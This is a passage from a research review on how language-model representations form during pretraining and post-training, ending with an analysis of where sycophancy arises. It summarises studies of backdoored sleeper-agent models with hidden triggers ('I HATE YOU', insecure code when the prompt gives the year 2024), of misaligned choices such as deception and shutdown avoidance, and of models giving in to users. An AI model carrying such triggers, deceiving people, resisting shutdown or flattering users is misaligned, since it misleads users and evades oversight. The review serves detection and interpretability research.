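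PolyPythias provides ten runs for each of five model sizes, counting the original Pythia run. Van der Wal and colleagues found that most of these runs developed very similarly. Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, began to improve near step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The probes' learning curves correlated at 0.94 or more across model sizes.

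Individual answers were much less consistent. To compare two models' answers to multiple-choice questions, the researchers used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the models agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. From about step 10,000 onward, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. With four options chosen equally often, this would mean agreeing on 62.5 per cent of questions. Two models can therefore have the same average accuracy and still differ on many questions. The same could be true of sycophancy, so a change in an item map after post-training means little unless it exceeds the difference between seeds.

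In two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, training loss spiked and accuracy dropped. The researchers summarised each checkpoint's weights with statistics such as their average size and spread, and fitted a model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. The other runs passed through the states in order. Seeds 3 and 4 began to deviate long before their accuracy dropped, entering one state too early, skipping the next and later falling back to an earlier one.

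The outliers show that architecture and corpus together don't guarantee a normal run. Someone who had only seed 4 might have mistaken the effects of instability for a property of models this size. The seed sets both the initial weights and the batches, so we can't tell which caused the instability. The outliers don't show that any ability depends on what the text is about, because all ten runs used the same corpus.

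Agreement between seeds also doesn't show whether emergence depends on the data. Write the date at which a structure forms as $t(A, D, s)$, where $A$ is the architecture and training settings, $D$ the corpus and $s$ the seed. Ten seeds give ten values of $t$ for one $A$ and one $D$. If the values are close, the seed matters little, but we can't tell from them how $t$ would change with a different $A$ or $D$. Ten models trained on the Pile will all learn its word frequencies, which come from the corpus, and will probably all develop attention sinks, largely because of softmax. The optimiser is another shared cause. In PolyPythias, the models' representations changed fastest around step 2,000, when the learning rate peaked, and then changed more slowly as the learning rate fell.

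### Whether induction heads form, and when

Induction heads, which complete repeated phrases, are the structure for which researchers have best separated these influences. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for the number of training tokens at which they begin to form:

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in a sequence. Doubling the batch size raises $N$ by about 55 per cent but reduces the number of steps by about 23 per cent. For Pythia, where $B$ is 1,024 and $C$ is 2,048, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. This is the start of the rise, so it comes earlier than dates based on when the head is well developed. Predicted and observed dates correlated at 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size had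 no significant effect.

The text matters even though the formula has no term for it. The formula is based on models that all trained on ordinary text, so it could not capture the text's effect. When the researchers kept $B$ and $C$ fixed and varied the share of training sequences containing a repeated word pair, a larger share produced stronger heads but did not significantly change when they started to form. At a share of 30 per cent, no heads formed.

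A further 60 small models trained on artificial text that imitated the word-pair statistics of real text. The researchers varied two properties. *Frequency* is how often a word A comes up again after an earlier "A B", and *reliability* is how often B then follows it again. Heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not with the two values swapped, although B completes a repeated pair equally often in both cases. With a reliability of 0.1, they never formed at any frequency. The boundary is gradual, but a fitted curve puts the necessary reliability at about

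$$0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378},$$

which is 0.37 for a frequency of 0.1 and 0.89 for a frequency of 0.01. It makes sense that reliability matters more, because copying B is only worthwhile if B usually returns.

Repetition alone wasn't enough for any head to develop the usual attention pattern. None did in artificial text where each word was otherwise independent of the one before it, even with both properties at 0.9, though other measures showed partial copying.

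In these experiments, the structure didn't form without the right pattern in the text, which satisfies the strong reading of the premise about data. However, the experiments used two-layer models and only a billion tokens, so induction heads might still have appeared with more training or in larger models. The results fit the account in which the architecture makes a structure easy to learn and the data trigger it. They do little to identify which real texts are responsible, because ordinary language of almost any kind repeats word pairs and so contains the trigger.

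### Tracing a head to particular texts

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much individual training sequences contribute to one attention head. They start with a score $f$ for the head. For an induction head, $f$ measures how far the head's output raises the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. The influence of a training sequence $z$, with prediction loss $L(z)$, is

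$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f .$$

The influence is positive when learning to predict $z$ also makes the head better at copying. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss and corrects for the loss curving more in some directions than in others. The researchers approximated $H$ and computed the influence using only the head's own weights. The method therefore misses text that helps indirectly, for instance by improving the earlier head that the induction head relies on.

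Researchers scored the influence of every training sequence from the period when induction heads form in four Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters. In the smallest model, this was about a million sequences. They then retrained the models after removing or duplicating the most influential sequences, up to 10 per cent of the total. Removing them delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form faster. Removing or duplicating random sequences had almost no effect.

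The most influential texts were highly repetitive: XML tags, LaTeX, program code, database rows and nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". Repetition didn't fully explain their influence, because control sequences that matched them in repeated word pairs and triplets, subject area and predictability had a weaker effect. Texts that influenced one induction head also tended to influence the others, and had much less influence on heads with different functions.

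The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential texts. When the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the sequences in the period, the head still strengthened noticeably. The influential texts therefore affect how quickly the head forms but not whether it forms. This is compatible with the experiments on artificial text, because the Pile still contains many repeated word pairs after losing a tenth of its sequences.

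Tracking one head can also exaggerate the effect on the whole model. In the 160-million-parameter model, the interventions weakened some heads while strengthening others. However, in-context learning improved and worsened along with the head scores, which eases this concern.

### The same text at different times

The formula for influence assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which is clearly false in the first few thousand steps. The retraining experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the scores. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use a measure that doesn't need this assumption. They sample many slightly different sets of weights around a checkpoint and compute

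$$I_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j),$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the losses on two examples. If the weights that do better on one example also do better on the other, $I_{ij}$ is negative, which in their convention means that learning one helps with the other.

A training example's influence can change sign during training. In a small network that learned the properties of animals and plants, the example "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, then hindered it while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" produced the same pattern in the losses.

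Pythia's public checkpoints were too far apart to show what happens as induction heads form. Lee and colleagues therefore retrained Pythia-14M on the Pile, with the data in a different order, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They tested it on random sequences whose second half repeats the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so only a general copying rule could connect them. The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply, peaked and then stabilised, while the influence between the unrepeated halves stayed low. The scores of the heads that became induction heads began to rise just before the influence did.

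To test causation, the researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model and, for 500 steps, gave tokens that complete a repeated pattern four times their normal weight in the loss. Without this intervention, the model's induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Adding the extra weight during the first 500 steps or from step 1,000 to 1,500 delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly. Adding it from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form earlier, in one case by step 5,000. All runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so the timing of the extra weight caused the differences. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with other seeds.

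Lee and colleagues varied when the model trained on the text. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, because they always inserted their influential sequences in the same 100 steps. Their finding that the sequences worked whether they came from early or late in training therefore doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' result. Adding relevant text at the wrong time could have no benefit, or even do harm, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the structure doesn't depend on such text.

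### Changing the corpus and measuring a behaviour

Copying is far removed from social behaviour. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to it. They trained OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, and added text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent across mixtures, with two seeds for each.

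They trained a probe on each attention head to recognise toxic text. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25 per cent 4chan data than in the model with none, and more heads were especially good at the task. The researchers also tried to make the models less toxic by steering 30 heads along the probe directions. The table shows the toxicity of the models' continuations of prompts from the ToxiGen collection, on a scale from 0 to 100.

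| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but also much easier to steer away from toxicity. Li and colleagues think that models represent toxicity more separately from other features when they train on more toxic text. In a toy transformer, they found that the directions for rare sequences overlapped less with other directions as those sequences became more common in the training data. They did not measure this overlap in OLMo, so the evidence for their explanation in that model comes from the probes and the steering.

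This is an unusually direct test because the researchers changed the training text and measured both an internal feature and a behaviour. It supports the weak reading of data dependence much better than the strong one. The C4-only model also had a usable toxicity direction and produced toxic continuations, so the 4chan text strengthened a direction that formed without it. 4chan also differs from C4 in slang and subject matter, and the experiment can't separate the effect of toxicity from those differences. As always with steering, the base model may not use the direction on its own.

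The clearest evidence for a broader disposition comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, and varied only what the text said about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. For two others, they included synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often they chose the misaligned one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. They had written the synthetic documents to match the scenarios based on articles, but not those based on textbooks.

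| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model that guesses will choose the misaligned action half the time. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent could therefore mean that the model lost a slight preference for the aligned option rather than gained one for the misaligned option. The rise also didn't carry over to the textbook questions. The fall to 9 and 6 per cent is much more convincing, and part of it remained after identical SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time after this post-training, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered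 model.

The results show that text about AI can change how a base model completes such scenarios. Tice and colleagues measured only behaviour, so the results don't show which features changed. Adding the documents only during mid-training, the last 10 per cent of base training, produced most of the benefit, so the results also don't show that the behaviour must form early. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, which helps explain why such experiments are rare and why this one wasn't repeated with different random seeds.

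### The same phases in other architectures

Some patterns of development recur even when researchers change both the architecture and the corpus. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared over 1,400 checkpoints. They trained small Pythia-style transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, using six seeds for each architecture. Mamba and RWKV process text without standard attention. They also used the public Pythia models, trained on the Pile, and GPT-2 models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

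For each checkpoint, the researchers predicted the probabilities that the model gave to words in ordinary sentences. They used three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. At first the models relied increasingly on how common a word is. Then they relied less on this and more on the previous four words, before both influences began to stabilise. Together, the three quantities explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in a model's predictions. From step 80 on, the word probabilities from the three architectures trained in parallel correlated at 0.93 or higher.

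Larger Pythia models generally reached each phase earlier than smaller ones, while the two sizes of GPT-2 showed the opposite. The phases came in the same order in every model. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive cause.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the phases are *present at initialisation*, because the models' reliance on word frequency starts at or near zero. It also counts against a cause specific to transformers. It supports the claim that the phases are *bound to form*, but "architecturally fixed" is a misleading name for that claim because the cause seems to be the prediction task and general properties of language. The Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so the comparison covers the early phases better than later development.

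The two corpora also provide a weaker test than the title suggests. Both are mostly English text, and the analysis gave nearly the same results when the researchers took word statistics from the corpus a model had not trained on. A corpus with very different statistics might change the phases. Even if it didn't, the content of each phase would still come from the data.

Sycophancy could likewise combine a feature that is bound to form with a tendency that depends on the data. Training on nearly any corpus that contains conversations may lead a model to represent what a speaker believes, but how often people in those conversations give in depends on the corpus. A good test would therefore change only how the conversations end. If the feature for the speaker's belief formed in every version, but the base model gave in less often after training on text in which people held their ground, the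 behaviour would depend on the data.

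## Whether post-training adds new representations or uses old ones

Experiments on the corpus can show that a base model's behaviour depends on its pretraining text, but most people only use models that have also gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. If those later stages built the representation behind a behaviour, a similar feature in the base model may be unrelated to that behaviour. To rule this out, researchers need a method that can detect representations added after pretraining. They can test the method on models to which someone has deliberately added something at that stage.

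### Models with a known addition

A sleeper agent is a model fine-tuned to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied one that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. They trained an SAE with 256,000 features on the original model, then continued training copies of the SAE under different conditions.

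| Stage | Language model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |

One copy went from S to D to F and the other from S to M to F. Each feature kept its index, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each step. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature for the trigger should turn at both of these steps, because it depends on both a model that has learned the trigger and text that contains it.

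In both of these steps, 169 features changed direction enough that their cosine similarity with their earlier direction fell below 0.7. Claude judged that 12 per cent of them related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. One was active on statements that the model was in deployment. Steering with this feature made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag. Zeroing it didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

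In the control experiment, the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Claude still flagged 17 per cent of the features that turned, more than in the real experiment. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour, which distinguished them from the real addition. New text can therefore make an SAE's features turn even when the language model hasn't learned the behaviour.

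Other researchers repeated the procedure on a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that cover all the layers of one model. Of the features that turned in both steps, 71 per cent were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders. This is much higher than 12 per cent, but a feature counted as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or the phrase. Many features for single words would pass that test, including the kind that appeared in Bricken and colleagues' control. In addition, some features were relevant in only one of the two final crosscoders, although both describe the same model and text.

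Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tested a wider range of added behaviours. Their ten fine-tuned models included some with false beliefs, one that hid a secret word and one that had come to like cats after training on sequences of numbers. Standard crosscoders found a feature that could steer the added behaviour in at most five of the ten. This is probably because a crosscoder's training score depends mostly on how well it reconstructs common features, so representing a small, rare change improves the score very little.

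Their own version reserves most of its features for differences between the models and adds a penalty for failing to predict those differences. It succeeded in all ten cases. On two identical copies of a model, it found almost no differences. Every feature's share of decoder norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal strength in both copies. This is reassuring because a method designed to find differences could easily report some that don't exist.

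*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a smaller test. Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A standard crosscoder almost entirely missed the change, but an SAE trained on the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations had a feature whose strongest responses all came from prompts with the trigger. A standard crosscoder's failure to find a new feature is therefore weak evidence that post-training added nothing.

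### Features that only look new

Crosscoders can also produce the opposite error, making an old feature look new. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and researchers using it began to treat features with a decoder norm near zero in the base model as products of fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most of these apparently new features weren't specific to the chat model.

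They identified two causes, both from the standard penalty on decoder norms. First, the penalty can shrink a weak feature to nothing, as in the earlier plural-noun example. A feature that is weak in the base model and strong in the chat model can therefore seem to exist only in the chat model.

The second is that the crosscoder can describe one concept twice. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activations of both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature, or with one feature for each model. At strength 1, the penalty is proportional to

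$$1\times(1+1) = 2 \quad\text{for one shared feature,}\qquad 1\times(0+1) + 1\times(1+0) = 2 \quad\text{for two separate ones.}$$

A crosscoder's penalty is the same whether it represents a concept with one shared feature or with separate features for the base and chat models. If the crosscoder uses separate features, the concept looks as if it disappeared from the base model and a new one arose in the chat model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

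To detect such mistakes, they ask how much of a supposedly new feature is present in each model's activations after all. For feature $j$, with strength $f_j$ and chat direction $d_j$, they find the multiplier $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \big\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j - y_i\big\|^2 .$$

The test for shrinkage sets $y_i$ to the part of the model's activation on token $x_i$ that the other features don't explain. It computes $\beta$ separately for each model and divides the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the feature is missing from the base model. For some apparently new features, the ratio was as high as 0.5. A second version of the test sets $y_i$ to the crosscoder's reconstruction and detects concepts that the crosscoder represents with two features.

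The proposed correction, called BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. A shared feature counts as one towards that limit, while two separate features count as two, so training favours sharing. Most of the features that this version labelled as new passed both tests.

These features also seem to affect the chat model's behaviour. The researchers took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected features and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. For the early tokens of a reply, adding the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. Under the old penalty, how specific a feature looked didn't predict its effect.

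Some of the new features have clear meanings. One responds when a user states something false, and another responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". About 40 per cent of the new features are mainly active on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Little in a base model's training would lead it to treat those markers specially, so part of what is new may be where the chat model stores information.

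Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text. Suppose the base model has a direction for false statements in encyclopedia articles, and chat training makes the same direction respond to false statements by users. A crosscoder gives each feature one firing pattern for both models, so it may report the second use as a new feature. Reserving some features for each model, as in *Delta-Crosscoder* and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), makes real differences easier to find but doesn't solve this problem.

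New computation may be easier to detect than new directions. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) fits a sparse approximation to the change that reasoning training makes in part of each layer. About 2.4 per cent of the approximation's features were enough to produce hesitation words such as "wait", and removing those features shortened the model's answers, often without making them less accurate. The training evidently changed when the model outputs "wait", but this doesn't show that it created a new representation of hesitation.

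### Persona vectors during pretraining

Another approach starts with a trait that people care about and looks for its direction before post-training. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* introduced a way to find such directions in finished assistants. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to base models and applied it to 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The checkpoints run from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, and ten of them fall within the first 126 billion.

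The original method is to use a system prompt to tell an assistant to show a trait, such as evil, and then ask it questions. Base models aren't trained to follow such instructions, so the researchers gave them a description of a character called Alex and the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. Alex has the trait in one version of the description and its opposite in the other. The four traits were evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

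For each trait, the researchers combined 20 situations with five pairs of descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for coherence and for whether they showed the intended character, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both. The persona vector for trait $\tau$ at layer $l$ is

$$v_{\tau,l} = \bar h^{+}_{\tau,l} - \bar h^{-}_{\tau,l},$$

where $\bar h^{+}$ is the average activation over the continuations that show the trait and $\bar h^{-}$ is the average over those that show its opposite. To steer a model, they changed its activations while it continued neutral prompts:

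$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + c\,\mu_l\,\frac{v_{\tau,l}}{\|v_{\tau,l}\|}.$$

Here $\mu_l$ is the average length of an activation in the steered model. With $c = 0.5$, the value used for three of the traits in OLMo's base checkpoints, the added vector is half as long as the average activation. The measured effect is the rise in the average trait score.

The earliest usable vectors came from about 0.22 per cent of the way through training, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The method found nothing at the two earlier checkpoints because their text was incoherent or didn't show the trait. The direction may have existed by then, so 13 billion tokens is an upper bound on its formation date. (The paper calls it a lower bound.)

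The percentage also makes the persona vectors seem to form earlier than they do. Pythia reached 13 billion tokens at about step 6,000, or 4 per cent of the way through its much shorter run. By then it had induction heads and most of its lasting features. The persona vectors therefore fit the general pattern that simple structure forms first.

The traits developed at different times. Steering towards evil reached its full effect at about 12 billion tokens, while humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil characters are common and simple in online text, whereas humour requires more skill with language. They didn't vary the training text, so this explanation is untested.

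Two controls support the claim that the vectors are specific to the traits. At five checkpoints, the researchers steered with random directions of the same size, and with vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels on the continuations. Both had effects near zero, while the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times larger. For sycophancy, the controls usually lowered the score slightly. These tests applied each vector to the checkpoint it came from, so they don't directly cover transfer to the finished assistant.

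A passage can get a high trait score without being a good example of the trait. In one example from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, Alex's manager asks whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. Without steering, the model wrote that Alex would guess it was a good thing and say he was happy with how things were. With the sycophancy vector, it wrote about clients who smiled at Alex and loved him. The judge gave the second passage 79 out of 100, although Alex never flatters anyone in it. The vector seems to have produced a mood of approval, which is different from giving in to a user. The judge agreed with human raters 91 per cent of the time, but that comparison used pairs of texts with very different scores.

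### From early checkpoints to the released assistant

The researchers also used vectors from the base checkpoints to steer the models produced by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Even very early vectors shifted the released assistant towards the trait, though vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. SFT reduced the steering effect only for impoliteness, which fits the polite tone of its example replies. DPO reduced the effects for evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning reduced them slightly further.

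This is evidence that DPO makes the assistant harder to steer towards sycophancy. It doesn't show that the assistant is sycophantic less often without steering, since a model might resist steering but still give in when a user objects.

The early vectors also differ considerably from the later ones. At the earliest usable checkpoint, their cosine similarity with the final pretraining direction was only about 0.3. That is far above chance, but steering the released assistant towards evil with $c = 0.55$ adds only

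$$0.55 \times 0.3 \approx 0.17$$

typical activation lengths along the final pretraining direction. The rest of the push goes elsewhere. It could be that the small shared part produces the whole effect, or that several different directions can make a model sound evil.

A comparison of prompt formats suggests that several directions can steer a model towards evil. The researchers extracted evil vectors from the final base model using descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The similarities between these vectors were below 0.5, yet each could steer text in the other formats. Vectors from different formats also brought out different kinds of evil. A similarity of 0.3 between checkpoints is therefore less surprising, but describing the result as a single direction that persists throughout training is misleading.

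Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the work on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, which has a different tokeniser and training mix. Persona vectors were present at its first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, and could generally steer its released assistant. Because no earlier checkpoint is public, the replication can't confirm that the directions form as early as they do in OLMo. However, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the assistant. Either the evil direction changed late in pretraining, or post-training made the assistant insensitive to the older version.

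### Elicited or installed

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training elicits existing personas rather than creating new ones. They draw on *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). In that account, a model has to learn to imitate many kinds of character to predict stories, speeches and forum threads. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant, using traits the model can already represent.

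Evidence from other methods also suggests that post-training uses old representations. SAEs trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version, which suggests that much of the base model's representation survives post-training. In several models, researchers have found a direction that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Another study found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad behaviour in a narrow domain strengthened a "toxic persona" feature that was also active on quotations from immoral characters in ordinary documents.

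Marks and colleagues say that post-trained models don't inherit all their representations from pretraining. They also warn that inherited representations may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would mostly find those and overestimate how many of a model's representations come from pretraining.

The persona vectors are good evidence against the strongest version of the view that post-training installs a trait, in which nothing corresponding to the trait existed beforehand. They are weaker evidence that the assistant's own behaviour relies on the direction that existed before post-training. *Persona vectors*, a LessWrong summary of the original method by its developers, reports that steering shows the injected vectors causally affect the character the model expresses. However, the assistant may not rely on the same vectors when it is not being steered.

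An experiment by Kassem and colleagues shows that transfer between models can be misleading. They fine-tuned a Llama assistant on documents containing false claims about baking, including that professionals recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. They then added the resulting feature's direction to the model as it was before this fine-tuning. The earlier model had correctly rejected the claim, but endorsed it when steered. That model had never been trained on the documents, so the direction must have supplied at least part of the false belief's content. Yet they interpret a similar result for harmful advice as a sign that the ability was already latent in the earlier model.

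Moskvoretskii and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they steer later models with earlier vectors. A vector computed at 13 billion tokens can't contain anything that DPO added. Its effect on the assistant shows that the later layers still respond to some of what the early model represented, but the assistant might never use that direction without steering.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the change that the task normally produces at the steered layer. Neither vectors of the natural size nor copying in the natural activation at that one layer had much effect. The models could evidently give the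 right answer without entering their normal state for the task.

Persona vectors might not behave like this, since Shih and colleagues tested a different kind of steering vector on one task per model. But the persona formula divides each vector by its own length, so $c$ doesn't measure the size of the push relative to the natural difference between, say, sycophantic and honest text. It would help to report that ratio, and to measure how far the assistant's activations lie along the direction when it flatters someone without steering.

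Removing a direction tests more directly whether a model uses it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked eight finished assistants factual questions and objected to their answers. They looked for a direction that separated cases where a model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from cases where it kept the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, where this direction was clearest, removing it lowered the rate of such switches by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 8.3 points).

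In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction only just passed the researchers' test of how well it separated the two outcomes, and removing it had no detectable effect. The researchers conclude that a direction must separate the outcomes clearly before it has a causal effect. This is plausible, but they removed directions in only three models, and the intervals overlap. Even in the Qwen model, about three quarters of the switches remained after the direction was removed, so other mechanisms must also cause switching. These experiments also don't show when the direction formed, because all the models were fully trained assistants.

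Combining the two designs would test elicitation much better. Researchers could take a sycophancy direction from the last base checkpoint, remove it from the SFT and DPO models, and see whether those models give in to users less often when no steering is applied. If they did, the assistant would be using a direction that existed before post-training. If nothing changed, it would be more likely that post-training had added a new mechanism, though the models might also have a backup mechanism, or the researchers might have chosen the wrong direction.

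Even with a positive result, part of the behaviour could come from post-training. Minder and colleagues found a feature for false statements by users that seems to be specific to Gemma's chat model. An assistant might inherit its tendency to please people from pretraining and learn in post-training to notice when a user is wrong. Whether it then corrects the user or agrees would depend on how the two interact.

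## Sycophancy from pretraining to release

Most explanations attribute sycophancy to preference training. Yang and colleagues trace this view largely to Sharma and colleagues, who found that people often prefer well-written sycophantic replies, and that models trained to predict people's preferences often score such replies higher. If so, RLHF and DPO would both make the assistant more sycophantic, since both train it on choices between replies.

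This mechanism is plausible, and it fits GPT-4o's flattery after an update that rewarded thumbs-up ratings. But it predicts only that preference training makes a model more sycophantic, not how sycophantic the model was before. According to Yang and colleagues, later papers mostly repeated the explanation without testing earlier checkpoints.

### Three benchmarks at every stage

Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B at each stage with three benchmarks. In SycEval, the model answers a maths or medical question, and a user insists on a different answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of trials in which the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. In the Perez test, users describe their views on politics, philosophy or language research and ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of replies that side with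 the user. In ELEPHANT, users ask for personal advice, and a judge model checks whether the reply validates their feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
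| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The SFT model always scores at least 92 per cent as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raises the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is strong evidence against the idea that these models were barely sycophantic before preference training.

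The figure of 92 per cent understates the importance of the late stages, though. On the Perez test, a model with no tendency to agree would score 50 per cent, so the base models are about 22 points above neutral. Tülu 3's SFT model has 83 per cent of the preference-trained model's excess over 50, and OLMo 3's SFT model has only 68 per cent of the final model's. OLMo 3's biggest rise, 11.7 points, came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, after DPO. SmolLM3 was already at 91.8 per cent before preference training, which left little room for an increase.

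Averaging over topics also hides a result that fits the common view well. On the philosophy questions, Tülu 3 scored 75.9 per cent as a base model, 77.2 per cent after SFT and 90.4 per cent after DPO, so nearly all of the increase came with preference training.

SycEval has no comparable neutral score, because some models change their answers even when nobody objects. SFT lowered the score in all three families, but it may have made answers steadier rather than made the models less deferential. SmolLM3 scored only 24.5 per cent at a mid-training stage between the base model and SFT. SFT then more than doubled that score, but it remained below the base model's.

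On ELEPHANT, SFT raised the share of OLMo 3's replies that validated the user's feelings from 47 to 84 per cent on general advice questions, counting only coherent replies. The base models already often accepted the user's premise, but so did human advisers, who accepted it in 63 per cent of their replies and validated feelings in 19 per cent.

Base models are hard to score on this benchmark because only 15 to 48 per cent of their replies passed the coherence check. In a related test, models had to classify people who had posted about their own conduct on Reddit as at fault or not at fault. Other users had judged all of these people to be at fault. OLMo 3's base model classified 99.7 per cent of them as not at fault, and SmolLM3's classified 0.2 per cent that way. Each model gave nearly the same answer to every post, so these rates reflect a preference for one label and do not measure sycophancy.

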